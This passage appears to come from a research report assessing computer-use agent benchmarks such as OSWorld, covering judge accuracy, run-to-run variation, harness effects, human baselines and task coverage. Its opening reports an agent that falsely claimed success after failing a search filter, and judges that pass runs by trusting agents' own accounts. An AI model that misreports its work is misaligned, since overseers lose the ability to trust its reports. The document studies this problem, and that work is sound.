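In an early test of 12 judges, Lù and colleagues found that even the best was wrong on about three in ten of the runs it passed. The judges often accepted what the agent wrote about its own work. In one run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

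Judges have improved since then, though not on difficult cases. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs from websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the correct verdict on 89.7% of the runs, followed by GPT-5.5 with 89.5%. On 284 especially hard runs, most of which the human reviewers had also disagreed on, Claude's accuracy fell to 69.7%, and the average across judges was 52%. About 70% of the hard runs were failures, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have been about as accurate as Claude.

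Every judge's most common mistake was passing unfinished work. Overall, the judges wrongly passed three runs for every one they wrongly failed, probably because they rely heavily on the agent's text. When Sun, Cheng and colleagues removed the written record of the agent's reasoning and actions, the judges' accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average. Changing the number of screenshots made very little difference.

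This weakness could matter more for AI research than for office tasks. Research often ends in a written report, and a judge that relies on the report may accept a result that the experiment doesn't support. Using several judges doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote among the best three was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. Running the same judge again on the same evidence also changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts.

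Better evidence seems to help judges more than extra votes. Rosset and colleagues built a judge that selects the most relevant screenshots for each item in a rubric, so that it doesn't miss something that appeared briefly midway through a long run. On two sets of human-labelled web runs, it passed 1% and 8% of the failed runs, while an older judge, WebVoyager, passed 45% and 60%. When WebVoyager used the same underlying model as the new judge, GPT-5.2, it passed fewer failed runs on both sets but rejected more of the real successes.

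When Rosset and colleagues rescored GPT-5's runs with their own judge, GPT-5's score fell from 90.6% to 71.0% on one web benchmark and from 62.5% to 39.9% on another. The true drops are probably smaller, because their judge had rejected nearly a third of the real successes in the human-labelled sets. They also reviewed 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled as successes, and considered 8 of them failures. By this stricter standard, the official web checkers would have even more false successes.

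A judge can also inspect the computer itself. The verifier built by Sun, Yu and colleagues can read files and databases after the agent has finished, so it can detect, for example, that an edit visible on the screen was never saved. On OSWorld, a simple judge that saw only the final screenshot agreed with the official verdict on 73.4% of runs and passed 27.9% of the runs officially recorded as failures. The verifier agreed on 79.5% and passed 13.9%, and most of the recorded failures it passed were successes that OSWorld's own checkers had missed. These figures count a run as a fail when the verifier gave no verdict. It gave one on 78% of runs and agreed with the official verdict on 88.7% of those.

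## Do scores repeat, and can they be compared?

Even if every task were graded correctly, a single run of a benchmark could mislead. An agent that duplicates the right two slides on one run may copy the wrong slide on the next, even with the same model, instruction and starting screen. This happens because a language model's output is partly random and computers don't always respond at the same speed. Forecasters' comparisons can also mislead, because different teams obtained the scores with different harnesses, on a test that has changed over time.

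### What an average hides

Imagine two agents that both score 80%. The first has an 80% chance of passing any task. The second always passes the same 80% of the tasks and never passes the others. If *p* is the chance of passing a task in one run, then over *k* runs:

chance of passing at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

chance of passing every time = *p*ᵏ

Over five runs, the two agents look very different:

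| Invented agent | Average run (%) | Tasks passed at least once (%) | Tasks passed all five times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80 | almost 100 | 33 |
| Always passes the same tasks | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The second agent is much easier to leave unsupervised, because a research team would soon learn which jobs it can't do and give those to a person. The team would have to check the first agent's work every time.

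*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of Agent S3, a harness from Simular, on OSWorld with GPT-5 as its model. The agent passed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% in all ten runs, so the result depended on the run for roughly 42% of tasks.

They also ran three agents three times each. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran the newer GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks. The last column of the table shows the share of tasks each agent would have passed on every run if all tasks had been equally difficult for it.

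| Agent | Runs | Average run (%) | Passed every time (%) | If all tasks were equally difficult (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 3 | 50.8 | 35.7 | 13 |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 3 | 57.6 | 45.4 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 5 | 87.2 | 84.0 | 50 |

All four are closer to the consistent agent than to the erratic one, and GPT-6 Astra is very consistent. It passed 42 of the 50 tasks in every run, two in four runs out of five, and six in none. But Aggarwal and colleagues left out tasks that depend on the live internet, which removed one source of variation, so the table is only weak evidence that newer models give more repeatable results.

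GPT-6 Astra's methods varied more than its results. For example, it passed one spreadsheet task, cleaning up a column of film titles, in two different ways. In one run it entered formulas row by row and took 97 seconds. In another it filled the whole column with a single formula and took 40 seconds.

### Why an agent fails a task it has passed before

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested several possible causes of the variation between runs, again with three runs per task. They first removed the randomness in how the models choose words. This raised the share of tasks passed in all three runs from 12.5% to 18.0% for one small model, OpenCUA, and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, UI-TARS-1.5, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. All three models still passed some tasks in one run and failed them in another, presumably because the computer's timing varied.

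Cosmetic changes to the screen that don't affect the tasks can also change scores. In one test, they lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 had a smaller drop that could have been due to chance, and Kimi K2.5's score hardly changed.

Unclear instructions had a larger effect on GPT-5. One task was to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a table, using his Google Scholar page. The instruction did not specify which of his papers to list or which link to copy, so the agents made different choices. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a language model rewrite such instructions to include everything the checker required. The success rate on the LeCun task rose from 0% to 100%. Across all the tasks, the share passed every time rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude, and slightly for Kimi.

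The rewritten instructions included details that a real user might not think to specify. Some of the improvement therefore came from helping agents satisfy strict checkers, which is a problem with the checkers' verdicts more than with the agents.

Feedback after a failure helped even more. A simulated user with information about what the checker expected explained what was wrong and let the agent try again up to five times. Kimi's share rose from 35.7% to 63.4% with these explanations, and to 49.6% when the agent learned only that it had failed. This is encouraging for AI research, where people often give vague instructions and clarify them later, but such feedback is possible only if somebody notices the failure.

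The last possible cause was that agents choose a different plan each time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared successful and failed runs, wrote a plan based on them, and gave it to the agent for its next attempts. After two rounds, GPT-5's share rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, in addition to the gain from clearer instructions. Claude's did not improve. The researchers suspect this is because Claude often solved tasks with code, whose effects don't always appear in the screenshots used to write the plan.

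### Sampling error

A benchmark is also only a sample of the tasks that someone might give an agent. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 80% on OSWorld's 361 tasks has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. A score of 20% on OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks has a margin of about 8 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 12% to 28%.

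Running the same tasks again doesn't reduce this error, because the sample of tasks stays the same. Repeated runs only average out random variation between runs, which is usually smaller. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of XLANG Lab's official results, lists ten runs of Agent S3 with GPT-5, which averaged 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Most other entries are based on a single run.

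Two models that take the same test face the same tasks, so a comparison between them can be more precise than the margins suggest. What matters is the tasks on which they disagree. If *b* is the number that only the first model passed and *c* the number that only the second passed, McNemar's test calculates:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good. On the official leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%, a difference of about nine tasks. If the models disagreed on 21 tasks, split 15 to 6, the value would be 3.86, just above the threshold. If they disagreed on 41, split 25 to 16, it would be 2.0, below it. Xie and colleagues publish the recorded runs behind the official results, so anyone could count the disagreements.

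### How OSWorld changed

XLANG Lab addressed roughly 300 problems in OSWorld-Verified, the July 2025 corrected edition of OSWorld. Some involved the computers that ran the test rather than the tasks, and the lab found that a score could depend on the speed of the tester's machine. For example, one task asks the agent to insert a picture at the cursor. To prepare it, the harness opens a document and presses the down arrow eight times. If the document was still loading, the cursor ended up in the wrong place before the agent had done anything.

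The lab moved the test to Amazon's cloud service, where it can run up to 50 virtual machines at once and finish in minutes instead of more than ten hours. It also moved the task files out of Google Drive, which had sometimes blocked downloads when too many people requested them. Some testers had been using their own altered versions of the tasks, occasionally to get higher scores, so the lab offered to run agents itself. It also accepts recorded runs from institutions it trusts, so a "verified" score doesn't always mean that the lab ran the test.

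Epoch AI found that the July release changed most of the instructions, although the lab had tried to leave them alone. The lab changed about another 10% in the following months. Epoch AI considers this very unusual for a benchmark that is supposed to stay fixed.

Corrections make the test fairer but can make a model look better than before. Suppose the lab changes the instructions for 36 tasks, and a model now passes 12 that it used to fail because of unclear wording. Its score rises by more than three points, though the model is the same. Some tasks also depend on live websites, which change outside the lab's control.

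It is hard to tell how much the July release changed scores, because testers often changed other settings at the same time. Operator's score, for example, fell from 38% to 31%, but most of that fall may have come from a change in the step limit, so it may not show that the new edition was no easier. According to Steel.dev's *OSWorld* leaderboard (2026), OpenAI's original figure used a different step limit, and another team got 32.6% with 50 steps. On the corrected edition, Operator scored 31.3%, also with 50 steps.

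The best way to measure progress would be to run old and new models on the same edition. XLANG Lab did this for about a dozen models in July 2025, but later entries have been added one at a time.

### What the harness adds

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has at least four published scores on OSWorld:

| Test | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, average of three runs | 70.2 |
| Official leaderboard, one run | 72.1 |
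| Anthropic's revised harness | 78.5 |
| Pointer Agent, a harness that also lets the model run code | 81.5 |

The lowest and highest scores are 11 points apart, which is more than the gap between many competing models. Kimi K2.5's scores differ even more, from 50.8% in the repeatability study to 63.3% on the official leaderboard.

Step limits are one reason for such differences. On the official leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. But Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with 100 steps than with 50, so extra steps don't always help. The amount of work in a step also varies. Aggarwal and colleagues found that Kimi K3 averaged nearly 13 actions per step in one set-up, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged about one in another. The same step limit would therefore allow Gemini far fewer actions.

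A company can gain several points by revising its harness, without changing its model. Steel.dev, which collects scores that companies publish, lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 79.6% originally and 85.4% on Anthropic's revised harness. R&D World (2026), a trade publication, also gives the 85.4% figure and attributes it to Anthropic's system card. The revision widened the model's lead over GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had reported at 78.7%, from 0.9 points to 6.7.

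The AI software company Vellum, citing another Anthropic system card, attributes a similar revision for Claude Opus 4.7 to two changes. Anthropic fixed a fault in the tool that lets the model zoom in on the screen, and raised the model's output limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. The published scores don't show how much each change contributed. The fix probably made the test a better measure of the model, but it also made the new scores hard to compare with older ones.

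Some harnesses run each task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. With GPT-5, this raised Agent S3's score from 62.6% to 69.9%. The agent could pass about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, so this selection achieved roughly half of the possible gain.

With Claude Opus 4.5, Agent S3 averaged 66.0% on a single attempt and reached 72.6% with the best of ten, also using GPT-5. Epoch AI recorded the same 72.6% as the outcome for the AI Digest survey at the end of 2025. If this is the same result, the best AI system had by then matched the students' completion rate only with ten attempts at each task. Repeated attempts may be acceptable in research if they are cheap and harmless, but they would be a bad way to restart machines in a computing cluster.

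No harness suits every model and setting. Aggarwal and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with two harnesses, a direct connection and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. At low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the model thinks before acting, Codex scored 75.6% and the direct connection 61.8%. At medium effort, the direct connection led by 8 points. On 50 tasks, 8 points is four tasks, so chance may explain some of this.

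These effects also make the indicator claim harder to test. If random harness differences add noise to computer-use scores, they weaken the correlation with research scores:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in computer-use scores that is real)

If the true correlation is 0.8 but half of the variation comes from harnesses, the observed correlation would be about 0.57. Harnesses could also make the observed correlation too high. A company that builds good harnesses for computer use may also build good ones for research tasks, and its models' scores on both would then rise together for reasons that have little to do with the models.

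### What "above human level" means

The latest official results in Yutori's copy date from August 2026. These are some of the highest:

| System | Type | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Harness that can run code | 90.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | General model | 86.0 |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Harness that can run code | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | General model | 83.4 |
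| Muse Spark 1.1 | General model | 80.7 |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | Computer-use model | 80.4 |

All six are well above the human baseline of 72.36%. Companies have reported similar scores themselves, such as 86.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

But the baseline is a low standard, because the students had never used the programs. Epoch AI suspects that many of the tasks that took them longest did so because they had to learn a program such as GIMP as they went. An experienced user would presumably have been faster and made fewer mistakes. The baseline also has its own sampling error of 4 to 5 points.

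Some of the students' failures were probably not their fault either. Xie and colleagues did not analyse why the students failed, but Epoch AI assumes that the reasons included unclear instructions, faulty tasks and a lack of motivation. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible to pass and the students failed all of those, they passed about 80% of the rest. The share of faulty tasks in the original edition was probably higher than a tenth, because Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks even after the corrections.

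The official website still gives the 2024 human score, which comes from the uncorrected test, while current agents take the corrected one. A fairer comparison would use scores from people retested on the corrected version, including some who use the programs every day, but nobody appears to have published one.

"Above human level" therefore means that the leading systems complete more short tasks than students who were new to the software. For some models, whether they beat the students depends on the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored just below the students on the official leaderboard and six points above them on Anthropic's harness. Neither result shows whether an agent could replace an engineer who has used the same monitoring dashboard for years, which is what matters for the component claim.

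### Speed and cost

Completion rates don't show how long an agent takes. Aggarwal and colleagues ran 56 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort on identical virtual machines. They timed each run from when the agent received its instruction until it finished or reached its limit. The table shows six results. The scores include partial credit and cover only 50 tasks, so they aren't comparable with the official scores.

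| Model and reasoning effort | Score (%) | Seconds per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6 | 127 | $0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6 | 127 | $0.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8 | 90 | $0.53 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6 | 444 | $0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6 | 86 | $0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8 | 74 | $0.01 |

The first four scores are within two points of each other, but Kimi K3 took almost five times as long as GPT-6 Astra at low effort, and Gemini cost less than a sixth as much as GPT-6 Astra at extra-high effort. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took 14 to 21 minutes on average and cost $6 to $8 per task.

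Aggarwal and colleagues chose the 50 tasks so that the scores of nine test agents would follow the same pattern as on the full set of 295. To check the method, they left out one agent at a time, chose the tasks using the others, and predicted the missing agent's score on the full set. The average error was 2.2 points. With 49 or 51 tasks it was more than 4, so the low error at 50 was probably partly luck.

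More reasoning sometimes saves time. At low effort, Gemini 3 Flash Preview kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations. Raising the effort to medium cut its average time from 492 to 268 seconds and increased its score from 33.6% to 57.6%.

A faster connection to the computer can make an agent slower. Agents usually wait two or three seconds between an action and the next screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues cut this wait to a few hundredths of a second or less, but GPT-6 Astra's average time rose from 90 to 99 seconds. The screenshots now arrived before the programs had responded. In one case, the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and took another 5.8 seconds to request a new one.

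The fastest accurate agents are only slightly faster than the students, whose median time was 112 seconds. This is a rough comparison, between an average and a median on different sets of tasks, but it suggests that agents make screen work perhaps a quarter faster. In the invented 100-hour research project, where coding is 20 times faster, the 10 hours of screen work would shrink to 8 and the overall speed-up would rise from 6.9 to 8 times. A researcher who already knows the software might save no time. A company could run many agents at once, but only tasks that don't have to wait for each other would finish sooner.

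## Do the tasks cover ordinary computer use?

A correct and repeatable score can still mislead if the tasks cover only a small part of what people do on a computer. OSWorld's tasks are realistic but narrow. All of them run on Ubuntu, and most use free programs such as LibreOffice and GIMP, though Windows and Microsoft Office are much more common. Epoch AI doubts that the difference matters much, because developers probably train their models on every operating system, and there is some evidence that training on one helps with another.

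Most of the tasks are also small pieces of a larger job. The median task needs six basic actions, such as clicks or text entries. In a typical one, an image is open in GIMP and the agent has to fill the background with green without changing the object in front. Only 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, at 104 actions, is to mark students' multiple-choice tests and enter the results in a spreadsheet.

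About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. One is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend. Its checker looks for particular elements at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's page, so no agent can pass if TripAdvisor rearranges the page.

### How far typed commands go

Epoch AI judged that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal. In one, the user asks the agent to close a frozen LibreOffice Writer from the command line. Another is to install a VS Code extension from a file, which takes a single command, though many people would use the menus. In a further 30%, the agent can replace much of the intended screen work with terminal commands and Python scripts. These percentages reflect how often Epoch AI's two reviewers agreed. They are estimates of what is possible, and Epoch AI did not measure how often agents work this way.

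In one task in the second group, a spreadsheet is open in LibreOffice Calc, and the agent must fill every blank cell in a block of four columns and 30 rows with the value from the cell above. A person would do this in the spreadsheet window. An agent can look at the screen once to find out which file is open, then write a short script with openpyxl, a Python library for editing spreadsheets, to go down each column and fill in the blanks. After saving the file, the agent may have to reload it in Calc, which could still hold the old version. It passes just like an agent that clicked on every cell, even though it has hardly used the mouse.

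Some agents take this route. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, installed openpyxl to collect contact details in a table, even though its harness had no separate tool for running code. On the official leaderboard, agents with such a tool score considerably higher than those that work only through the screen.

The two groups make up 45% of the test, which probably understates the share of tasks that current agents can complete with typed commands alone. In one of the comparisons described earlier, a GPT-5.5 agent limited to typed commands passed 54% of a nearly identical set of tasks under OSWorld's own checkers, and a higher share after an audit.

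A rising score may therefore reflect better coding. Suppose an agent passes 40% of the tasks of every kind, and its developer then improves only its coding. It now passes 90% of the tasks that suit commands and scripts, which make up 45% of all tasks. Its overall score rises to 62.5%, though it is no better at using a screen.

This overlap also ties OSWorld scores to coding tests. Let an agent's OSWorld score be *wc* + (1 − *w*)*u*, where *c* is its coding skill, *u* is its skill with screens, and *w* is the share of the score that depends on coding. If the two skills vary equally between models and have no connection with each other, the correlation between OSWorld scores and coding skill is:

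*r* = *w* / √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²)

With *w* at 0.15, the correlation is 0.17. With *w* at 0.45, it is 0.63, close to the median of 0.68 that Epoch AI found for benchmarks in different categories. Tests of two unrelated skills could correlate that strongly just because one test also requires some of the skill the other measures.

The overlap supports the indicator claim, though in a rather uninteresting way. OSWorld may predict research ability partly because it is a coding test. The overlap is a problem for the component claim, because a high score is weaker evidence of screen skill if the agent could have earned much of it with scripts.

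Removing the coding tool only partly solves this. *Qwen-CUA* reports 86.2% for a model that received only screenshots and acted only through the mouse and keyboard, so a high score doesn't require a separate tool. But OSWorld's desktop includes a terminal, which an agent can open with the mouse.

### Guessing what the user meant

Many OSWorld instructions also leave the agent to guess what the user wants. One task is to align the first text box to the right on slide 3, in the centre on slide 4 and to the left on slide 5. "Align" could mean moving the text within its box or moving the box across the slide. On two of the slides, the box is part of a group, so "the first text box" could mean the top box or the whole group. One of Epoch AI's reviewers thought the task was hopelessly ambiguous. The other guessed that it meant aligning the text in the top box, which is what the checker tests.

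Epoch AI was surprised by how often the hardest part of a task seemed to be guessing what ambiguous instructions meant. An agent could know LibreOffice well and still fail because it made a reasonable but wrong guess. The students completed 72% of the tasks in 2024, so Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28%. That limit is probably too low, because the students may have guessed correctly on many ambiguous tasks.

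The reviewers also noticed that people who knew the usual conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to find a task hopelessly ambiguous, so OSWorld partly tests knowledge of those conventions. *WordInferBench* (2026) tests something similar more directly, with 92 tasks in which an agent must infer from a Microsoft Word document how to edit it.

OSWorld's agents can't ask anyone to clarify a vague request, as a careful colleague would, so a lucky guess scores as well as a well-founded one.

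### Windows, macOS and office software

As *ANCHOR* (2026) explains, Windows Agent Arena applies OSWorld's method to Windows 11. It has 154 tasks across 11 applications, and each task requires only one application. In *CUA-Skill* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5 completed 50.3% of the tasks, or 57.5% when the best of three attempts was counted. GPT-5 is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current agents.

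*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests work that crosses between programs. It has 181 tasks for 17 Windows applications, and about 78% of the tasks use at least two applications, for example to take figures from Excel and send them by email. A model judges the final result and about five checkpoints per task. The best agent, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with screenshots and an accessibility tree, had a partial score of 50.3% but completed only 20.4% of the tasks.

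Those results are also from older models, and some are hard to believe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed none of the tasks from screenshots alone, though it scored 62.9% on OSWorld-Verified. The set-up is a more likely cause than the move from Ubuntu to Windows, which could hardly explain so large a drop. Every general model had to use the same format for its actions, and the step limits were tight. The hardest feasible tasks took an expert about 28 actions on average, and the agents had 40 steps.

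On WindowsWorld tasks that needed about 11 actions, 46% of attempts succeeded when the task involved a single application, but only 14% did when it involved several. The groups must have been small, because the benchmark has only about 40 single-application tasks, but the gap suggests that moving information between programs is difficult in itself. OSWorld has relatively few tasks that involve several applications.

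*MacAgentBench* (2026) has 676 tasks in 25 applications on Apple's computers. Nearly 60% of the tasks involve both the screen and typed commands. The benchmark scores tasks by fixed rules and gives partial credit on those that span several applications. It is much easier to run than macOSWorld, an earlier test that takes 15 minutes to reset the machine for each task.

*Qwen-CUA* reports scores for the same four models on this benchmark, on OSWorld and on two tests of less common software. All the agents worked only through the screen.

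| Benchmark | Software | Qwen-CUA | Qwen3.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Everyday programs on Ubuntu | 86.2 | 73.3 | 78.7 | 83.4 |
| MacAgentBench | macOS programs | 69.2 | 57.1 | 66.7 | 58.4 |
| ScienceBoard | Scientific programs | 64.5 | 35.5 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| Gym-Anything | More than 200 programs for many occupations | 46.3 | 33.1 | 45.6 | 47.3 |

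The tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so the lower figures don't show how much skill the models lose on unfamiliar software. Comparing the models with each other is more informative. Qwen3.7 was five points behind GPT-5.5 on OSWorld but almost 30 behind on scientific programs. Claude was ahead of GPT-5.5 on Ubuntu but behind it on macOS. OSWorld scores alone would not have revealed the wider gap or the change in ranking.

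Office work is a large part of OSWorld, and it was still difficult for agents in mid-2026. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.4, working through the screen, completed 51.3% of the word processor tasks in LibreOffice, 61.1% of the spreadsheet tasks and 78.1% of the presentation tasks, with fewer than 40 tasks in each group. They also examined 80 of GPT-5.4's failures across all the applications they tested. In 61% of these, the agent made a mistake in carrying out a procedure, such as skipping a confirmation or doing steps out of order. In the other 39%, it couldn't find the right control.

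Some benchmarks are now dedicated to Microsoft's programs. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses Word, Excel and PowerPoint tasks from a national certification exam, with 7,118 criteria that a program can check. The exam gives its scores a meaning outside AI research, unlike percentages on OSWorld. But office tasks don't necessarily test how well an agent can use a graphical interface. *WordInferBench*, for example, ran its Word tasks with coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which work through typed commands.

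### A computer with a past

OSWorld's virtual machines contain little beyond what each task needs, while a real computer holds years of messages, bookings and half-finished documents. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MYPCBENCH*, built a computer with that kind of history. It belongs to Michael Scott, the manager in the American sitcom *The Office*, who is already logged in to 17 web applications modelled on services such as Gmail, Slack and Airbnb. It holds 2,398 emails and 1,812 bank transactions, and its records are consistent. For example, his trip to Philadelphia appears in his bookings, bank charges, calendar, boarding passes and messages. Tests on live websites can't easily include such records because they exclude sites that require a login.

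The 184 tasks come from requests that people made to a real AI assistant. In one, a user named Michael asks what he usually tips on food deliveries. The answer isn't written anywhere on the computer, so the agent has to work it out from his past orders. A model judges each run against 3 to 13 requirements, and the agent completes the task only if it meets all of them.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55.4% of the tasks, with a partial score of 81.8%, and GPT-5.5 completed 29.3%. Opus 4.6 completed 66% of the tasks in one application but 36% of those that involved seven or more. *Qwen-CUA* gives newer scores, without a terminal tool, of 62.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 47.3% for GPT-5.5. These are probably partial scores, because in the launch tests without a terminal, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 50.5% and a completion rate of 23.9%.

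MyPCBench is stricter about shortcuts than OSWorld. In one run, a Claude model had to look into three projects on a planning board. It got the information by sending commands to the application instead of opening the projects on screen, so it failed the requirements to open them. If the user only wanted the information, failing the model seems harsh. Requiring on-screen steps makes MyPCBench a better test of screen use than OSWorld, but a worse measure of how helpful an agent would be.

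A terminal can also distract an agent from the task. GPT-5.5 did better with a terminal only when Jang and colleagues told it to use the terminal for looking things up and carry out the user's request on screen. Without that instruction, its partial score was roughly 24 points lower than with no terminal. It tended to find the answer and stop before doing the rest of the work.

This kind of searching resembles a researcher's daily work more than most OSWorld tasks do. To find out why a colleague changed a training setting in March, an agent might have to compare a chat thread, a planning board and a results file. MyPCBench includes the chat and the planning board, but they cover a paper salesman's work rather than a researcher's.

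### Scientific and data-science software

*OSWorld-Science* (2026) has 146 tasks in specialist programs for chemistry, physics, medicine and other fields. Its checkers inspect results such as molecular structures, plots and measurements, and give partial credit. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average score, 73.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 57.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 57.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored about 91% on a sample of 50 ordinary OSWorld tasks but only about 6% on the OSWorld-Science chemistry tasks, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 44%.

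Only 24 of the 146 tasks require the graphical interface. For the rest, the agent can also type commands, and how much it does so depends mainly on the program. Graphical actions made up 29% of the steps in OpenFOAM, which simulates fluid flow, and 90% in Praat, which analyses speech. Successful runs relied more on commands, but this difference disappeared among runs by the same model in the same field. Stronger models probably use more commands and also succeed more often for other reasons.

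Some failures had little to do with controlling the computer. When Claude Opus 5 had to reconstruct a complicated molecule from a drawing, it got the atoms and bonds right but part of the three-dimensional arrangement wrong. It then checked its answer by converting it to other formats and back, which reproduced the mistake each time. Researchers make the same error when they test a result only against their own assumptions.

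*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) is probably the desktop test closest to AI research. It adds data-science tools to OSWorld's virtual machine and has 275 tasks, such as cleaning a dataset, training a predictive model and comparing it with others. Each task has a checker that inspects the final numbers, charts or model performance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, scoring 56.7%, while every open model scored below 1%.

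That second figure may support the component claim, since open models can write Python but often failed at operating the desktop and coordinating its tools, although they also failed at reasoning over several steps. Giving the same models the same data in a plain terminal would help separate the causes. The tasks are mostly programming. All of them use Python, 81% use VS Code and only 10% use Chrome. An agent can take any route to the result, as in OSWorld. Almost all of the tasks (95%) use tables of data, which is very different from training a large language model on a cluster of machines.

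### Research work that is still untested

The tools of AI research are starting to appear in work on computer-use agents. *CUA-Master* (2026) lists applications that include Amazon's cloud console, the cluster scheduler Slurm, and vLLM, which runs language models. Most of the development tools it lists work through typed commands, but the cloud console has a graphical interface. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) includes a category of analytics tasks on the web, and the best agent succeeded on these 68.8% of the time. WeaveBench includes monitoring dashboards, and TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company.

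None of these seems to test the screen-bound parts of AI research in the form in which a research team meets them.

| Job | Nearest test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a training run | WeaveBench, *WebArena-Pro* | Spotting a slow or unusual fault over several days |
| Replacing a machine through a cloud console | *CUA-Master* | Real permissions and costs, and machines that other people are using |
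| Finding the reason for an experiment in chats and plans | MyPCBench | Technical discussions, with decisions that nobody wrote down clearly |
| Checking how a new model's answers look to customers | WeaveBench | Judging quality when there is no reference result |
| Deciding from a plot what to try next | *OSWorld-Science*, *DSAgentBench* | A question to which the test's designers don't know the answer |

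The second row is the clearest gap for the component claim. If an agent chooses the wrong menu in a virtual machine, it fails one task and the tester restores the snapshot, but the same mistake in a live console could stop another team's training run. An agent would also have to handle expired logins and requests for approval. Most benchmarks leave these out because including them makes results hard to reproduce.

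The first row matters less to teams that have no experiment-tracking dashboard for an agent to misread. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine-learning research, organises the work this way. Its agents work in a terminal, and it records experiments with Git, a program that tracks changes to files, instead of a separate experiment tracker.

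## What do hour-long computer tasks demand?

Half of the original OSWorld tasks took a student less than two minutes. An AI researcher may need an afternoon to trace one fault through logs, messages and settings, so even a perfect score on two-minute tasks would be weak evidence that an agent could take over that job. XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 to test longer work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original ones.

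### How OSWorld 2.0 works

The tasks include filling in a visa application, completing a month's purchase orders, editing a video to match an example and rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. XLANG Lab wanted the length to come from steps that depend on each other, not from repetition or a string of unrelated jobs. Nearly two-thirds of the tasks require at least two applications or online services.

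A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from tutorials, manuals and the software itself, and took ideas from Reddit discussions and their own work. Interviews with practitioners supplied only a few tasks, so some workflows may resemble a good tutorial more than an expert's daily work.

The human times are estimates. Two annotators each chose a time range for every task, and XLANG Lab took the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one chose one to two hours and the other chose two to five, the midpoints would be 90 and 210 minutes, and the estimate would be √(90 × 210), or about 137 minutes. People also completed the tasks to check that they were possible, but the lab gives no human completion rate to compare with the agents' scores.

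Changes to live websites caused trouble in the original OSWorld. OSWorld 2.0 has 31 websites that the tester hosts, many of them copies of familiar services, such as MailHub for Gmail and TeamChat for Slack. The names differ partly so that an agent that closes a tab won't go to the real Gmail by mistake. The tester can load the same messages and records before every run, and the checker reads each site's final contents directly.

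The harness can also deliver new emails or chat messages while the agent is working, and these may change what the agent has to do. When information is missing, the agent can ask a simulated user, a language model that is given a few facts about the task and answers only from those. Both features make the test more realistic, but only 10 tasks depend on new messages and 6 on asking the user.

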